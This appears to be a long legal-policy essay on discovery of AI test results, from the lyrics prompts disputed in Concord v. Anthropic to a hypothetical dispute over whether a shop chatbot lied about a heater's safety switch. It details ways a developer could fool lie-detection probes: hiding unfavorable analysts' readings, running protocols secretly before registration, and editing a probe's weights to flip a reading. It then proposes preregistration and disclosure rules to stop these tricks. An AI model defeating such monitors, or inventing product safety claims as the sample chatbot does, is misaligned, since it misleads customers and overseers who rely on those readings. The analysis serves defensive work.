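In *Concord*, music publishers claim that Anthropic's chatbot Claude reproduces their song lyrics. By May 2025 they had given Anthropic all 4,659 pairs of prompts and outputs they had relied on, but Anthropic also wanted the pairs they had not relied on. The publishers had alleged that it was easy to get lyrics out of Claude, and Anthropic argued that this would be untrue if each success had taken hundreds of failed attempts.

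In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied Anthropic's request for all of the publishers' prompts, including those not meant to produce lyrics. She agreed with *Tremblay* that the failed prompts were work product, but found that the publishers had waived protection to a limited extent. Under the law of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, a waiver must be "closely tailored" to what the opponent needs and go no further than fairness requires. The publishers had cited the prompts' outputs only as examples, and it was still unclear how they would prove that infringement was easy. Van Keulen therefore denied the request "without prejudice", so Anthropic could ask again when the publishers' evidence became clearer.

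Anthropic kept asking for disclosure, and Judge van Keulen granted more each time. By October 2025, the publishers planned to use their own tests to show that Claude's guardrails against reproducing lyrics had failed. Van Keulen found a "limited and narrow waiver" and ordered them to disclose how many of their prompts were in a sample of Claude records, how many of those produced lyrics, and how many triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed to produce lyrics.

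Anthropic then requested the same numbers for about 15,000 other records it had found by searching for titles and lyrics. In the *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers objected that these records were not a random sample, so the numbers could mislead. Anthropic replied that the publishers could explain this at trial. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025), van Keulen ordered disclosure but barred Anthropic from asking witnesses about the numbers in depositions (questioning under oath before trial).

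Her order of December 18, 2025, required the most disclosure. The publishers now said their investigator and employees would testify that they had gotten lyrics past the guardrails with prompts that "anyone could do". Van Keulen held that Anthropic could not cross-examine these witnesses properly without seeing the prompts that had failed. She ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output, successful or not, that investigators and client witnesses had submitted after the lawsuit began. This included prompts that lawyers had drafted for them, according to the order as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025). Prompts that only the lawyers had used stayed protected.

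She still refused to order the publishers to produce the prompts from their investigation before the lawsuit. They planned to use that investigation mainly to show ease of use and willfulness, and she thought statistics would be enough to test those claims. She wrote that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator", according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026). The statistics had to separate lyrics, disputed results, guardrail refusals and other harmless outputs.

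The publishers' tests were as private in December as in May, but by December the publishers had said how they would use them. In *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking,'* Cox and Dabdoub (2026) advise companies to decide in advance whether they will ever use AI tests as evidence, and not to build a case on them unless they can show that the record is complete. In March 2026, the publishers filed a *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which asks the court to decide part of the case without a trial and discusses both Claude's outputs and the guardrails.

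### Applying the rulings to probe readings

A customer challenging a probe reading would need the unfavorable test results more than Anthropic did in Concord. If Claude prints a copyrighted lyric once, a thousand refusals do not change that, and only suggest that ordinary users would rarely see the lyric. But an "honest" probe reading is a measurement that may be wrong, and other readings of the same sentence are some of the best evidence of whether it is.

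The three numbers from October 2025 would help a great deal. From the counts of "honest" and "lie" readings, a court could work out the combined odds for independent probes without the developer having to reveal how any probe worked. But the court could not tell from the counts whether probes are near-copies of one another. The customer needs the settings for that, and *Tremblay* protects settings that reflect a lawyer's thinking. An engineer usually chooses the layer or threshold, so a developer would have trouble presenting that choice as a lawyer's opinion. The wording of a follow-up question such as "Did you lie?" is closer to the prompts in *Tremblay*, especially if a lawyer wrote it.

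The customer also has less chance than OpenAI and Anthropic did of reconstructing the hidden tests, because a developer that probes its own model leaves no records with the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the chatbots that their opponents had tested. Anthropic had many of the publishers' prompts in its records, and asked for the investigators' usernames and email addresses so that it could tell those prompts from ordinary users' prompts.

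### Hiring five analysts and calling one

Under Rule 26, a testifying expert must disclose the data she considered. A consulting expert's findings stay private unless exceptional circumstances make it impracticable to get the same information another way. A developer could use the difference as follows:

1. Its lawyers save the activations for the disputed sentence and hire five analysts as consultants. The analysts work separately and report only to the lawyers.
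2. Each analyst trains one probe and applies it to the sentence. Four get "lie" and the fifth gets "honest".
3. The lawyers name the fifth analyst as a trial witness. She discloses her code, training data, layer, threshold and score.
4. Under oath, the customer's lawyers ask how many probes she tried. She answers truthfully that she tried one. She doesn't know about the other four because nobody told her.
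5. The customer's lawyers ask the developer whether anyone else probed the sentence. The developer refuses to disclose its consultants' findings, and the customer has to argue for an exception without knowing what they found.

Nobody has lied, and the fifth analyst's report is complete, but the court would probably give her reading far too much weight.

The scheme works only if the lawyers keep the four "lie" readings away from her. If she considers them in forming her opinion, she has to disclose them. The customer can also ask whether she knows why the lawyers chose her, or who supplied her training examples.

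A 2026 ruling makes it riskier for one expert to make all the runs. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, the historian Naomi Oreskes and her assistant used an AI tool to find relevant documents among those Shell had produced. In May, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to produce her prompts because they were part of her methodology. The foundation had said nothing more existed, but the assistant had mentioned prompts in a sworn statement. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) says the order appears to be the first federal decision of its kind and has thin precedent behind it. The foundation objected that experts have to disclose only the facts or data they considered, and the district judge put the order on hold.

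If the ruling stands, an expert whose AI agent tried 624 probes would probably have to hand over her instructions to the agent, and the customer could also seek the agent's logs. The customer still could not get discovery from the four silent consultants. A developer determined to hide readings would have more reason to divide the work among several people.

The customer could also cite the December order in *Concord*, which covered tests by people other than the lawyers once the publishers had put the investigation at issue. But that order concerned waiver of work product, and the developer would respond that the rule on consulting experts is a separate protection, which it does not give up by calling one of five experts to testify.

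The customer has a better claim to exceptional circumstances when the model is closed, because no outsider can compute its activations. The developer could defeat that claim by letting the customer's expert run her own probes. That would also help the customer, because the expert could repeat many of the hidden tests.

### Lawyers' tests and routine monitoring

Work-product protection depends on why someone created a record. In *Torf* (2004), which van Keulen cites, the Ninth Circuit asked whether a document with more than one purpose would have existed in substantially similar form without the prospect of litigation. A score that the heater chatbot's monitoring system recorded during the conversation would have existed anyway, so the developer probably couldn't withhold it as work product, even if it later sent the score to a lawyer.

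A reading that an engineer takes the day after the complaint arrives, without asking a lawyer, is harder to classify. Two rulings from February 2026 reached different results on similar questions. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff refused to protect 31 documents that a criminal defendant had created with Claude, partly because no lawyer had directed the work. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected material that a woman representing herself had prepared with an AI tool. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) treats the two as consistent, because Warner was preparing her own case and Heppner had acted without the lawyers who were preparing his. The text of Rule 26 protects material that a party prepares itself, which would help the developer. But Baker Donelson's *A Legal Framework for the Discoverability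 of AI* concludes that how much a lawyer directed the work is often decisive.

A cautious developer would therefore have its lawyers commission every probe from the first day. But if its safety team normally probes the model after any serious complaint, the customer could argue that the team would have taken the same readings anyway. The developer's written procedures would be good evidence of that practice.

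### The English answer: Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon

English courts attach a condition to switching experts. In *Edwards-Tubb* (2011), a man who had fallen in a kitchen at the pub company JD Wetherspoon claimed that the accident had left him with chronic pain throughout his body. Nobody had found an organic cause, according to McKeown in Local Government Lawyer. Before suing, the man named three orthopedic surgeons he might use, and one of them examined him and wrote a report. When he sued, he relied on a different surgeon and withheld the first report. The company knew about it because the second report mentioned it, according to Fenchurch Law's *Unfavourable expert reports*.

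A lower court let the claimant use the second surgeon unconditionally. The Court of Appeal reversed and held that a party who wants to change experts should usually have to disclose the first report. In England, a party needs the court's permission to use an expert, so the court could make disclosure a condition of permission. The first report remains privileged, and the claimant can keep it secret by giving up the second expert. New Mexico's Rule 11-707 gives people who take polygraph tests a similar choice.

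Suppose the heater developer's first analyst gets a reading of "lie" and its second gets "honest". The court would see only the second reading, which favors honest error by 9 to 1, unless the condition applied. It would then see both readings, which cancel out if the probes are independent and have the 90/10 error rates.

Maitland Chambers' *Adams & Ors v Allen & Overy & Ors (2013)* reports that an English court held in 2013 that the principle applies in every field of litigation. But a court can impose the condition only if it learns about the first expert. The injured man had named his surgeons to the company, whereas a developer could consult five analysts before naming anyone. The Court of Appeal was also more willing to protect advice that a party obtains privately before engaging with the other side.

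Parties in US federal courts do not need permission to call an expert, so an American judge has no obvious point at which to impose the condition. She could get a similar result by treating the use of one reading as a waiver of protection for the others, or by refusing under Rule 702 to admit a reading unless the developer accounts for every other run on the sentence.

### The case for keeping unfavorable tests private

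Work-product protection exists so that lawyers can investigate their own cases honestly. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the Supreme Court reasoned that if opponents could demand lawyers' files, lawyers would stop writing things down. Similarly, an engineer who expects the customer to read every probe score might avoid testing a doubtful theory, or describe her results to the lawyers only by phone. The developer might then fail to discover that its chatbot had lied, and fight a claim it should have settled.

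The protection also helps customers. The customer's lawyers will probably ask the chatbot the heater question many times in different wordings. If they had to hand over every attempt from the start, the developer would learn which theories they had tried and abandoned.

Disclosure could also discourage developers from probing at all. Suppose the chat logs put the probability of a lie at 30%, so the developer expects to win. The 90/10 probe has a 34% chance of giving a "lie" reading, which would raise that probability to 79%. An "honest" reading would only strengthen a case the developer already expects to win. If the customer will see every reading, the developer does better not to run the probe.

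This is a good objection to a rule that makes every reading discoverable, but a much weaker one to rules like those in *Edwards-Tubb* and New Mexico, where disclosure depends on use. Under those rules, the developer can run the probe and learn that its chatbot probably lied, and it has to reveal the "lie" reading only if it wants the court to rely on a different one.

Even a rule triggered by use could discourage a developer from running a second test. Suppose the probability of a lie is 70%, and the developer's first reading is "honest", which lowers it to 21% and puts the developer ahead. A second, independent run has a 26% chance of reading "lie", which would bring the probability back to 70%, and another "honest" result would help the developer little, so it will probably stop after the first. The court then loses a useful measurement, but it is not misled, because it sees the only reading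 that exists. A judge who wants more readings can require several probes from the start or let the customer run the second test.

Supporters of the deterrence argument would need evidence of how developers respond to incentives, because developers also have reasons to probe their models that have nothing to do with lawsuits. OpenAI, for example, would still need its activation classifiers for cyber abuse if customers could obtain the scores. Protecting lawyers' tests would also do little for a developer that fears having to disclose its monitoring logs, because work-product protection usually doesn't cover those. It might stop monitoring for lies, or delete the scores quickly, which raises the separate problem of lost evidence.

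### What courts have made developers produce

Courts have ordered AI developers to hand over large samples of chatbot conversations. In *Concord*, the publishers wanted 25 million prompt-output pairs from Claude's users and Anthropic offered 1 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025). Magistrate Judge van Keulen ordered 5 million randomly selected pairs, half from before the lawsuit and half from after.

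The difference came down to how precisely the sample should measure a rare event. Both sides accepted a 95% confidence level, which corresponds to z = 1.96, and expected a proportion p = 0.00006 of the records to be relevant, or 6 in 100,000. If e is the margin of error as a share of p, the standard formula for the sample size is

n = z²(1 − p) / (p · e²)

Anthropic's 25% margin of error requires a sample of about 1 million records, and the publishers' 5% requires about 26 million. Van Keulen settled on about 11.3%, which requires 5 million records, of which about 300 should be relevant.

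The customer in the heater dispute could ask for a similar sample to measure how often the chatbot invented safety features, with and without the sales instructions. The sample could be much smaller, because a shop's chatbot might do this in 1 of every 100 relevant conversations. With p = 0.01 and a 25% margin, the formula gives about 6,100 conversations.

In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, news organizations and other plaintiffs first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. The magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. He agreed that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' works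 could still be relevant, for instance to OpenAI's fair use defense, and held that the magistrate judge did not have to choose the least burdensome method. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that when one side runs the search, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete. A developer that offers to search its own probe logs would face the same objection.

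Both orders cover text. It is unclear whether any court has made a developer hand over a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, list access to both among the kinds that developers control and their opponents lack. The history of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA mixtures for prosecutors, is discouraging, since courts refused to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 disputes over access that Cen and colleagues found.

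One exception was *State v. Pickett*, in New Jersey in 2021. The defense could point to FST, a program that used the same general method. An audit of FST's code had revealed an undocumented design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt, and the auditors had the code only because another judge had ordered its release. Cen and colleagues describe a trap in which a party needs information about a system to justify its request, but cannot get that information until a court grants the request. In the heater dispute, the developer's own reading might provide a way out, because a developer that offers a score computed from activations can hardly claim that the activations are irrelevant.

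Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A developer that refuses to release its weights could run the customer's probes on its own computers and return the scores. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement for training data, giving lawyers for the *New York Times* and another publisher two virtual machines to search. The data on one of them disappeared after the *Times* had spent more than 150 hours searching, and each side blamed the other. A developer that hosts probes could also see which ones the customer's expert tries and discards. Unless a judge forbade the developer's lawyers to look at the logs of those tests, the developer would see all of the customer's failed runs while keeping its own private.

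## Clinical trial registration and a registered protocol for probing

In *Tremblay* and *Concord*, judges decided how much a party must reveal about tests it had already run. In drug regulation, disclosure begins before the test, when a company seeking US approval for a drug gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan for measuring and analyzing a trial's results. Researchers have compared the FDA's files with published articles, so medicine has unusually good measurements of how selective reporting works and how much registration helps.

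### What journals published about 74 antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the company had to report the results by the planned methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians used to check the analysis. Turner's team then looked for a journal article about each trial and contacted the company when they found none.

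| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The 51 articles presented 48 trials, or 94%, as positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA each presented a different, favorable result as the main one, when the planned main outcome had shown no significant effect. Nine of the 11 left out the planned outcome.

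The effect size in these trials is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data for all the trials and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the journal figure was 11% to 69% higher.

When the team used the FDA's data but included only the trials that reached a journal, the effect size was 0.37. So missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the inflation, and changes to the analysis within published trials account for the other 0.04. The equivalents for probes would be leaving out whole runs and changing a threshold after seeing the score.

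Turner's team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them, but doctors were misled to the same degree either way.

### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sponsored Study 329, a trial that compared the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) with a placebo and with another antidepressant, imipramine, in 275 adolescents with depression. A 2001 journal article concluded that Paxil was safe and effective at ages 12 to 18. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that the company had suppressed and misreported trial data, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts.

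In July 2012, GSK agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion. One of the crimes was promoting Paxil with false and misleading statements about its safety for children. Legal Newsline reported that the government also accused GSK of causing the publication of a misleading article, which claimed that a trial had shown a benefit in patients under 18. The $3 billion also covered other drugs and alleged false price reporting, according to the Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2012), so it does not show what Study 329 alone cost the company.

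Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the trial's data in *Restoring Study 329* and concluded that neither Paxil nor high-dose imipramine had worked and that both had increased harms, according to the summary Le Noury posted with the data. The team had the original case report forms for 34% of the participants, and these changed the account of the harms. For example, some events the company had recorded as "mood lability" belonged under suicidality.

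No one could have found that error from a list of results, because the results depended on the labels. Probe evaluations have the same weakness. If a developer reports that its probe reads "honest" for 90% of honest mistakes, the customer's expert needs to see the statements to check that they were mistakes.

The 2001 article carried no warning until 2025, when the journal published an expression of concern. In March 2026, a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force a retraction. The journal was still reviewing the article then, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

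### What registration changed

If researchers register a trial publicly before they enroll patients, anyone can check whether it produced an article and whether the article's main outcome matches the planned one. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers used it little at first. In 2004, a committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance. The next year, registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law, the FDA Amendments Act, legally required registration of the trials it covers and added a public database of results.

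Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 trials that the FDA considered positive and 7 of the other 15 (47%), up from 11% of such trials for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials, whereas the 2008 article counted 3 of 36.) Inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

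Six of the eight badly reported trials were never published in a journal. The other two appeared only in a combined article, which did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out and found a significant benefit. With the planned method, the combined effect was 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), which is not significant. Switched results of this kind fell from 11 of 51 published trials to 2 of 24, though the numbers are small.

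The researchers think the new rules played a major role in the improvement, but they add that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have caused much of it anyway.

Enforcement has been weak. As of January 2022, the government had left more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law uncollected. Many journals that officially require advance registration were still publishing trials registered late or not at all.

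The FDA's files were far more complete than the journals, even for the older drugs, because a company could not get a drug approved without submitting its trials. A court has similar leverage over a developer that wants to use a probe reading. Requiring registration before a reading can be admitted as evidence would probably work better than a general duty that an agency enforces with fines.

### Searching for a model and editing one

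*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines how a party to a dispute could exploit the fact that equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases. The experiments use models that take tables of data and predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay, not probes of language models.

They treat a model f as acceptable if its error L(f) on data kept out of training is close to the error L* of the best model from an ordinary search:

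L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L*

With ε = 0.01, for example, the error may be at most 1% higher. A party can get a favorable prediction from an acceptable model in two ways. In soft manipulation, it trains many plausible models and keeps one that gives the answer it wants. In hard manipulation, it trains one model and edits its internal numbers directly.

For soft manipulation, the researchers trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four standard datasets, adjusted most of them in several ways, and counted the people for whom some acceptable model reversed the decision. At ε = 0.01, the share ranged from 4.6% in a dataset on income to 48.5% in one on German credit applicants, and was 38.4% in COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants will be rearrested. Requiring models to pass four further checks, including one for fairness between groups, lowered the COMPAS figure to 22.9%, so stricter testing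 reduces a party's room to search but still leaves plenty.

The example closest to litigation concerns California wildfires. Here the models estimate

FAR = 1 − p₁/p₀

where p₀ is the probability that a fire grows extremely fast in today's climate and p₁ is the probability in a preindustrial climate. A FAR above 0.5 means that climate change was more likely than not responsible, which is the usual legal standard. There were 380 days of extreme growth. For 89% of them, the researchers found an acceptable model that reversed the sign of the FAR, and for 69% they found one that put it above 0.5. On at least 58% of the days, therefore, both sides in a lawsuit could have hired an expert with a well-performing model that supported them.

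Chou and colleagues then work out which kind of manipulation an outside auditor could catch. Each row of their table adds to the access in the row above:

| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation (editing) | Soft manipulation (searching) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| Permission to query the model | Missed | Missed |
| Training data and code | Caught | Missed |
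| A preregistered plan | Caught | Caught |

An auditor with the training data and code can detect an edited model by training it again and getting different numbers. Retraining won't reveal a search, though, because the model the party kept does come from the disclosed code and data. With a preregistered plan, the auditor can check whether the model came from the search the party had announced.

The table assumes that parties describe their work vaguely but don't lie. It also has no row for a complete log of every model the party tried. A list like the one New Mexico requires for polygraphs would also expose a search, if it were complete.

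The researchers also mapped 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards for high-stakes models, including the general rules for expert evidence. None requires preregistration. The researchers recommend it for expert evidence, where they consider it to add little burden because the expert performs only one analysis.

### Editing a probe

The experiments do not cover probes, but the researchers' proof about hard manipulation applies directly to linear probes. They show that if a model's score is a weighted sum and the test cases are few and varied enough, someone can change the score of one chosen case to any value without changing the others.

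The toy probe with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and bias b = −0.5 scored the activations h = (2, −1, 0.5) at 0.6, which is a "lie" at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose these activations belong to the disputed sentence, and the probe's accuracy was measured on two test statements with activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Changing the last weight from −0.4 to −0.8 does not change either test score, because the last activation is zero in both statements, but it lowers the disputed sentence's score to 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.4, which changes the reading to "honest".

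Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so this trick works on a test set of a few hundred statements. It would not be guaranteed to work on a test set with more statements than dimensions, but an edit that barely changed the other scores might still go unnoticed. It is easier to require the training data and code and have someone retrain the probe.

### A registered protocol for the heater dispute

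Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for studies that treat language models as experimental subjects. It asks for the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, rules for excluding responses, and an account of any earlier trial runs. A protocol for the heater dispute could adapt it as follows:

1. Question. Did the model represent "this heater switches itself off when it tips over" as true when it wrote the sentence? The standard is what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, not what a salesperson character might believe.
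2. Model. The analyst uses the exact checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that answered the customer. The deposit includes its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file, along with the software version, the sales instructions and the full conversation.
3. Statements. The analyst scores the disputed sentence, averaging over all its tokens. As a check, she also scores the same claim in 20 conversations about heaters that do have the switch.
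4. Training data. She trains three linear probes, one on simple facts, one on answers given under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and one on role-plays. Each set includes false answers that follow instructions and true answers that break them.
5. Layers. For each probe, she uses the layer that best separates lies from honest answers in 200 tuning examples, none of them about heaters.
6. Threshold. She averages the scores over each answer and sets the threshold so that 10% of a separate set of honest mistakes score above it.
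7. Validation set. She tests each probe on 200 new honest mistakes and 200 new lies told under sales instructions. A probe qualifies if it reads "honest" for at least 80% of the mistakes and at most 20% of the lies.
8. Result. The registered reading is whatever at least two qualifying probes agree on. If no two agree, the result is inconclusive.
9. Stopping rule. Each probe scores the disputed sentence once, and the analyst adds no further probes, whatever the result.
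10. Failed runs. If the software crashes before producing a score, she fixes it, repeats the run and logs the crash. If she finds an error after seeing a score, she reports both the original and the corrected score. She also reports the scores of probes that fail to qualify, but they have no vote.
11. Earlier runs. The developer lists every probe that it has already applied to the disputed conversation or to a close imitation.
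12. Deposit. The developer deposits the plan, data and code with the court or an independent registry, which records the time. The customer has 30 days to object. After the runs, both sides receive every score.

The exact checkpoint matters because a tool made for one version of a model can fail on another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on one copy of a small language model and applied them to copies that differed only in their random starting point. The autoencoders reconstructed the other copies' activations worse than a constant guess would have. The copies seemed to store similar information, but in rotated coordinates. McCann reports a similar rotation between checkpoints from different stages of one training run.

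An engineer who finds an error after a "lie" reading may correct it under the rule for failed runs, but the court sees what the correction changed.

The validation set is probably the hardest part to build, because someone has to find 200 false statements that the model believes. One could collect product questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer in ten neutral trials, much as Hollinsworth and colleagues confirmed what their models believed. This would miss occasional mistakes, and the heater answer may have been one.

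With a fixed protocol, the analyst can measure the error rate of the whole procedure, including the vote, without having to guess how often the three probes make the same mistakes. Suppose the vote is "honest" for 187 of the 200 honest mistakes and 13 of the 200 lies. The likelihood ratio of an "honest" result is then 187/13, or about 14. Because the sample of lies is small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30, but even 9 would be substantial evidence.

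### Secret runs before registration

Preregistration is a weaker safeguard for probes than the comparison with drug trials suggests, because a developer can know the result before registering the protocol. A drug company cannot, since the patients have not yet taken the drug when it registers the trial. With a probe, the disputed sentence already exists, and the same probe always gives it the same score. The developer could therefore try twenty protocols in secret, register one that gives an "honest" reading, and get the same reading again after registration. The timestamp would be genuine, but with independent protocols and the 90/10 error rates, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.14.

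Vaccaro discusses a similar objection, that researchers can explore widely and then register only what worked. Her template requires them to disclose earlier trials and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. She concedes that dishonest researchers can still lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. That seems right for a developer whose engineers may have to testify under oath, but the record does little about an engineer who secretly saved the activations to her own laptop.

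A developer could deposit a standing protocol when it releases a model, to cover every later dispute about that model's statements. The developer could not have tuned this protocol to a disputed statement, because the model would not yet have written it. Courts cannot easily require such a deposit from a developer that has not been sued, but they could give more weight to readings taken under the protocol.

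For a protocol written after the complaint, the court could make some choices at random. Suppose the parties agree on 12 acceptable probes, and the developer secretly knows that only three of them read "honest". If the majority reading of three probes decides the result and the developer picks the probes, it can win every time. If the court draws three at random, the chance that at least two read "honest" is 28/220, or about 13%. The draw has to cover choices that affect the reading, such as the training data. Drawing only a random seed might not help, since seeds barely mattered in Mahale's preregistered circuit study.

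### Protocols that favor one side

A developer can also write a biased protocol without looking at the disputed sentence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the four conventional probes tended to rate a false answer that followed instructions as more honest than a true answer that violated them. A developer that knew this could register three of those probes, follow the protocol exactly, and still be likely to get an "honest" reading for a lie the model was instructed to tell.

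The validation set is the main protection against this. Probes that respond to obedience should do badly on lies told under sales instructions and fail to qualify. But the developer could fill the set with lies its probes catch, so the customer's expert should write half of them. Having an analyst independent of both sides run the protocol would help for the same reason.

A plan can also contain tests that are impossible to fail. McCann set four numerical thresholds before analyzing his smallest model. He reports missing one by a factor of 1.74 and discloses a departure from his original plan, candor that registration should encourage. But he also explains that the other three tests could hardly fail on the main version of the model because of how he had constructed the comparison. A judge who saw three passes and one near miss would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence. For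 each criterion in a plan, the customer's expert should ask what result would count against the developer.

The 30 days for objections give her time to do so. If neither side has seen a reading, both also have to argue about layers and training data without knowing which choice will help them. Either side may still be able to guess, but the developer will usually guess better because it knows its own model.

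Letting the two sides merge their models afterward would be less effective. Chou and colleagues tested an algorithm called Reconcile, which uses known outcomes to settle disagreements between two models. It resolved most of them, but when the researchers had picked the opposing model to reverse a decision, the reversal survived two to seven times as often as when they picked one at random. The heater dispute also has no known outcome for the sentence that matters.

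### Methods that change within months

Probing methods can become outdated before a lawsuit reaches trial. Von Klinski's team did not publish a probe that withstood their obedience test until 2026, so a protocol from 2025 would have relied on weaker probes. A standing protocol deposited when a model is released could be several years old by the time of a trial.

The protocol could instead fix the rule for choosing probes. For example, it could require the analyst to use the three published designs that perform best on the validation set on the day the complaint arrives. The analyst could then use newer methods without selecting them based on the answers they give, because the choice does not depend on the disputed sentence. Vaccaro's template permits such staged plans if the researchers write down the decision rules beforehand.

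If a better method appears after the analyst has scored the sentence, she can run it and label the result exploratory. The court would see both readings and could give the later one more weight if the new method is clearly better. A court that ignored the later reading would sometimes decide a case on a probe that every expert had abandoned. But a developer with an unfavorable registered reading has an incentive to claim that the registered method is out of date, so it should have to show on the validation set that the new method is better.

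Updates to the chatbot are a separate problem. Chou and colleagues doubt that preregistration suits models that companies keep revising, and recommend keeping dated versions so that any dispute is about the model that made the decision. If the developer has deleted the checkpoint that answered the heater question, nobody can recover its activations, even with a registered protocol.

### Multiverse reporting as a supplement

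Any single protocol is one of many defensible ones. In a demonstration, Vaccaro asked nine language models to estimate quantities after showing them an irrelevant number, varying the prompts, questions and treatment of outliers to make 2,430 combinations. She scored how far the estimates shifted toward that number, where 0 means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have truthfully reported a humanlike bias in three different models, or no bias at all.

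Vaccaro suggests registering the multiverse, the full set of combinations, along with a rule for summarizing them. In the heater dispute, the analyst could combine three sets of training examples with ten layers, four ways of reading the tokens and two kinds of linear probe, which would produce 240 scores. She would report the share of "honest" readings separately for each training set. She could also leave out probes that fail the validation test, as Chou and colleagues did with their additional checks.

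The registered vote should remain the main result. Its error rate is known, while the share of the 240 related runs that read "honest" has no obvious interpretation as a probability and can be high because of a shared flaw. The multiverse is more useful for showing how much the developer could have gained by searching in secret. If 95% of the runs read "honest", there was little to gain. If only 30% do and the registered reading is "honest", the court has some reason to suspect a secret search, because a developer that chose its protocol blindly would get an "honest" reading about 30% of the time, and one that searched first would get it almost every time. The result therefore multiplies the odds of a secret search by about 3.

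## Prosecutors' duty to disclose favorable evidence: Brady v. Maryland and Connick v. Thompson

A registered protocol constrains a developer that wants to show a court a probe reading, but it does little for a customer whose opponent ran the probes, disliked the results and didn't disclose them. New Mexico's polygraph rule has the same limit, because only use at trial triggers it. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors have had a broader duty to hand over some of the evidence that hurts their case, even if they never meant to use it.

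### From Brady to Kyles

Maryland tried John Brady and his companion Boblit separately for a murder during a robbery. Brady admitted taking part but said Boblit had done the killing, and his lawyer asked the jury only to spare his life. Before Brady's trial, his lawyer had asked to see Boblit's statements. Prosecutors showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Brady learned of it after the jury sentenced him to death and he lost his appeal.

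In Brady v. Maryland, the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds favorable evidence the defense has requested violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, if the evidence is "material either to guilt or to punishment". The rule applies even if the prosecutor acted in good faith, because it is meant to ensure a fair trial, not to punish prosecutors. Brady got a new trial only on his sentence because Maryland's highest court had found that Boblit's withheld confession could not have reduced Brady's crime below first-degree murder.

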